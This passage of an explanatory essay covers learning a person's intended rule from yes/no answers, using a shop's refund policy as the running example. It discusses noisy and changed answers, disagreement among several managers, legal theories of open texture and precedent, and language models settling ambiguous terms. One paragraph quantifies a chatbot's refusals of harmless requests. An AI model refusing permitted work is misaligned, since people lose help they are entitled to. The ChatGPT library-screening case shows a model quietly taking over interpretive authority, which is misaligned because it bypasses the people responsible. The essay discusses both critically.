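| None yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B, refuse (a mistake) | 5% | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| C, refuse | 9% | 9% | 1% | 81% |
| D, approve | 47% | 5% | 1% | 47% |
| B again, approve | 88% | 1% | 1% | 10% |

The ordinary loop would have stopped after case C with R4 as the only candidate. With weights, two more correct answers restore R1 to first place.

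Weighting also needs fewer answers than repetition. Nowak proves that, under certain conditions on the candidates and cases, the number of questions grows only in proportion to log N, as it does when all answers are correct. An answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 0.53 bits of information, so the best possible method would need about 19 answers to find the refund deadline, compared with 70 for repetition.

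Like repeated comparisons by a language model, both remedies fail if the answerer makes the same mistake every time. *Group-based Query Learning for rapid diagnosis in time-critical situations* (2009) calls this persistent noise. If the manager refused B again in the last row of the table, R4 would rise to 82%. No other question could correct this, because only B and D separate R1 from R4, and the manager has answered one correctly and the other incorrectly. Telling two candidates apart despite one persistent mistake requires at least three cases on which they differ.

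Angluin and colleagues examined what changes if the answerer says "I don't know" instead of making a mistake. They show that if a learner can efficiently identify a class of rules despite persistent mistakes, it can also do so despite "I don't know" answers, but they leave the converse open. In one version of their model, the final rule may give any verdict on cases where the answerer didn't know. They reason that if nobody can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it does not matter how the rule classifies it. This is reasonable for blurs, but a customer whose refund request falls in a doubtful area still needs a decision, and an arbitrary one could be unfair.

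### When carefully chosen questions lose their advantage

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated respondents who violate the usual assumptions about the people being asked. Most chose between two patients by scoring each with a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features and preferring the higher score. They answered 5 to 50 comparisons. The researchers compared two methods of selecting questions with random selection. One method always chose the pair closest to its current estimate of the respondent's decision boundary. The other, a Bayesian method, chose the pair with the highest expected information about the respondent's preferences. The researchers measured how well the learned weights predicted 1,000 other choices.

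In one set of simulations, people changed their weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Both methods beat random questions before the change. With five features, the Bayesian method often recovered quickly. For example, if people switched after ten questions to using only their most important feature, it was ahead of random questions again within ten more. With ten features and a later change, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the run. Outdated answers distort these methods' estimates and also determine which questions come next.

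The effect of noise depended on its source. Some simulated people had fixed weights but made mistakes, mostly when two patients scored nearly the same. For this group, the Bayesian method stayed ahead of random questions even when mistakes were frequent, but the method that asked about pairs near the boundary lost its lead as the noise increased. Other simulated people used slightly different weights for every question, as if their priorities shifted from moment to moment. For them, neither method had a clear advantage at almost any level of noise.

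In a third set, the learner could fit only weighted sums, but the simulated people used decision trees, combinations of features, or features the learner could not see. When the mismatch was small, choosing the questions still helped. When it was large, how the learner chose them made little difference, because even the best weighted sum described the people's behaviour poorly. This is again the problem of a missing rule, which more questions do not solve.

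These results come from simulated people with simple preferences, and Keswani and colleagues point out that other algorithms may be more robust. They suggest adjustments for designers who know the problem in advance, such as giving less weight to early answers if people are still forming their views. A designer who doesn't know can mix in random questions and check whether the learned rule predicts the answers to those.

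### Changed minds

Giving less weight to early answers helps only if later answers are better. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and they again did so more often on questions close to their own decision boundary.

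Over the sessions, some participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired and looked only at the one or two that mattered most to them, which would be a reason to trust their early answers. Or they may have learned through practice that the other features did not matter, which would be a reason to trust their later ones. A record of their choices is consistent with both explanations.

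The same problem affects the majority vote. Suppose the manager approves a type of refund three times and then refuses it twice. The majority verdict is right if the refusals were slips, but if the manager has changed their mind, it restores a policy they have abandoned. The designer can find out which happened by asking the manager why the last two answers differed. Keswani and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

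They asked members of the public hypothetical questions over at most two weeks, so their results are weak evidence of how doctors or experienced managers would answer. Designers could check their own respondents in a similar way by repeating a few questions on different days.

### Several managers

A group may be inconsistent even if each member is perfectly consistent. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, the more popular patient in each of the three controversial pairs received only 53% to 72% of the choices.

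Suppose the refund shop has three managers. One follows R1 and approves recent orders, another follows R2 and approves faulty items, and the third follows R3 and approves cheap ones. If they vote on each case, the majority decisions match R5, which approves orders with at least two of the three features, although none of the managers holds that rule. If the designer has listed only R1 to R4, asking about B and C again leads to R3, which two of the three managers disagree with.

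R5 may be an acceptable compromise, but a designer should not describe it as the rule the managers had in mind. The managers should see the complete rule and decide whether they want it.

Sometimes no compromise satisfies everyone. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) describes a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version gives harmful replies to 0.9% and refuses 3%. The developer can send each conversation to one of the two at random. If 55% go to the cautious version, the overall rates are 0.46% and 9.6%, which satisfies a safety team with a limit of 0.5% on harmful replies and a customer with a limit of 10% on refusals. But if a regulator then limits harmful replies to 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious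 version, while the customer's limit allows at most about 58%.

In Teh and Goldberg's model, the developer learns each party's limits by proposing mixtures and asking whether each one is acceptable. If no mixture satisfies everyone, the method looks for the one that violates the parties' limits least overall. The developer must first decide how to combine the violations, for instance whether to minimise the average or the largest. The yes/no answers do not determine that choice, because they do not show how one party's loss compares with another's. Teh and Goldberg mostly assume exact answers, an assumption they note suits automated tests better than human reviewers, who may be uncertain near their limits.

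### No vehicles in the park

The number of repeats required by the repetition formula grows without limit as the error rate approaches 1/2. Someone with no view on a case, who might as well toss a coin, has an error rate of 1/2. There may be no underlying verdict for that person's answers to obscure, even though statisticians would call them noise.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules always leave such cases, and called this their "open texture". His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Asking what the rule's makers intended may not help. They wanted peace and quiet in the park but may never have considered whether to give up a little of it so that children could enjoy their toys. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo,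 2026) quotes Hart as saying that lawmakers face a "relative ignorance of fact" and a "relative indeterminacy of aim".

Hart's argument is a deeper objection to the method than a missing candidate. The loop assumes that the intended rule already settles every case and that the answerer reports the verdict. In a case of open texture, there is no verdict to report. When the manager hears about the faulty kettle, they may realise that they never decided whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery. Their answer then creates that part of the policy, although the designer will log it as what the manager meant all along.

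Ronald Dworkin, whose work Caputo also draws on, disagreed with Hart. He held that even hard cases usually have a right answer, and that a judge should look for the reading that fits the earlier decisions and best justifies them in terms of principle. Several readings can fit those decisions equally well, so the judge has to reason about principles to choose between them. A manager who answers this way needs more time and information than a quick series of yes/no questions provides.

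The kidney allocation experiments can't distinguish between these views. People who change their answer 13% of the time may have a settled preference and report it imperfectly, or they may make up their minds anew each time.

### A ruling fixes the rule either way

A designer could reply that the distinction doesn't matter in practice. The refund agent needs a verdict on the kettle, and the manager's answer provides one. Caputo describes courts as working similarly. When several rules fit the precedents equally well, the judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice and policy and gives reasons, and later judges use the decision as a new precedent. On this view, the decision is useful even though the judge helped to make the law, and searching for discriminating test cases is a good way to find out which decisions somebody still has to make.

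This is a strong reply, and it justifies continuing to use the method, but not everything the method infers from an answer. Suppose the manager approves case B and refuses case C. The loop returns R1, which also approves A and D and refuses E and F. If the manager had R1 in mind, those four verdicts follow. If the manager decided B and C on the spot, the other four cases may still be open, and the designer has settled them without asking. For example, the manager might have approved B because it cost little, and might refuse D, where the item is expensive.

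Courts limit this kind of inference. A precedent governs similar cases, but a later judge can find that a new case differs in some important respect. It is often hard to say how far a precedent extends, and Caputo notes that even separating the rule a case establishes from the facts that illustrate it is not simple. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that judges can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the principle behind it. In the shop, the manager who follows R1 and the manager who follows R3 both approve B, one because the order is recent and the other because the item is cheap.

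A designer can apply the same caution by showing the manager what R1 implies for A and D before adopting it. The designer can also record the manager's reason for each ruling and refer a new case to the manager if that reason doesn't apply.

Courts also sometimes overrule their own decisions. Candidate elimination can't reverse a ruling, but if the designer keeps every ruling with its date and reason, the computer can recompute the remaining candidates without any ruling the manager has withdrawn.

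The type of uncertainty affects how much a ruling settles. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has no sharp boundary. "Within 30 days" is ambiguous if nobody has said when the 30 days begin, and a ruling on one kettle order can settle the point for all orders. "In good condition" is vague, and a ruling that a kettle with one scratch qualifies leaves it largely unclear whether a kettle with three does.

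### Who may answer

A designer who wants to know what a rule already requires should ask someone who knows the rule. If the answer will instead decide what the rule requires from now on, the person asked also needs the authority to make that decision. An experienced shop assistant may predict the manager's rulings very well but still have no authority to set the refund policy.

Language models can take over such decisions without anyone noticing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model picks one of a term's several legitimate readings without the discussion people would normally have. In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" under a law that left room for interpretation. The district screened its catalogue with ChatGPT instead of reviewing each book by hand, which left much of the interpretation to the model.

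People and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often choose one reading to be useful. But models particularly concern them because the same model may settle a question for a great many users, users often treat its confident answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author to appeal to. A court's interpretation, by contrast, comes with a named judge and published reasons, and the losing side can often challenge it. When a model interprets a contested term, the power to settle its meaning shifts towards the companies that design and deploy the model.

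The comparison with courts therefore supports the method only if the designer also adopts some of the procedures that make a court's rulings acceptable. A language model that answers in the manager's place can still sort cases and flag the doubtful ones. It can also present the possible readings and the arguments for each, as lawyers do for a judge, but whoever is responsible for the rule should make the ruling.

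In the refund shop, the manager can decide whether the 30 days begin with the order or the delivery, if consumer law leaves that choice to the shop. If the law gives customers a longer period, the manager may not shorten it, and the courts settle disputes about what the law means. OpenAI and Anthropic can rule on what their behaviour documents mean, because they wrote them and are responsible for them. But their rulings affect millions of people who had no part in writing the documents, and those people can reasonably ask to see how the companies settled disputed cases and to challenge the results.
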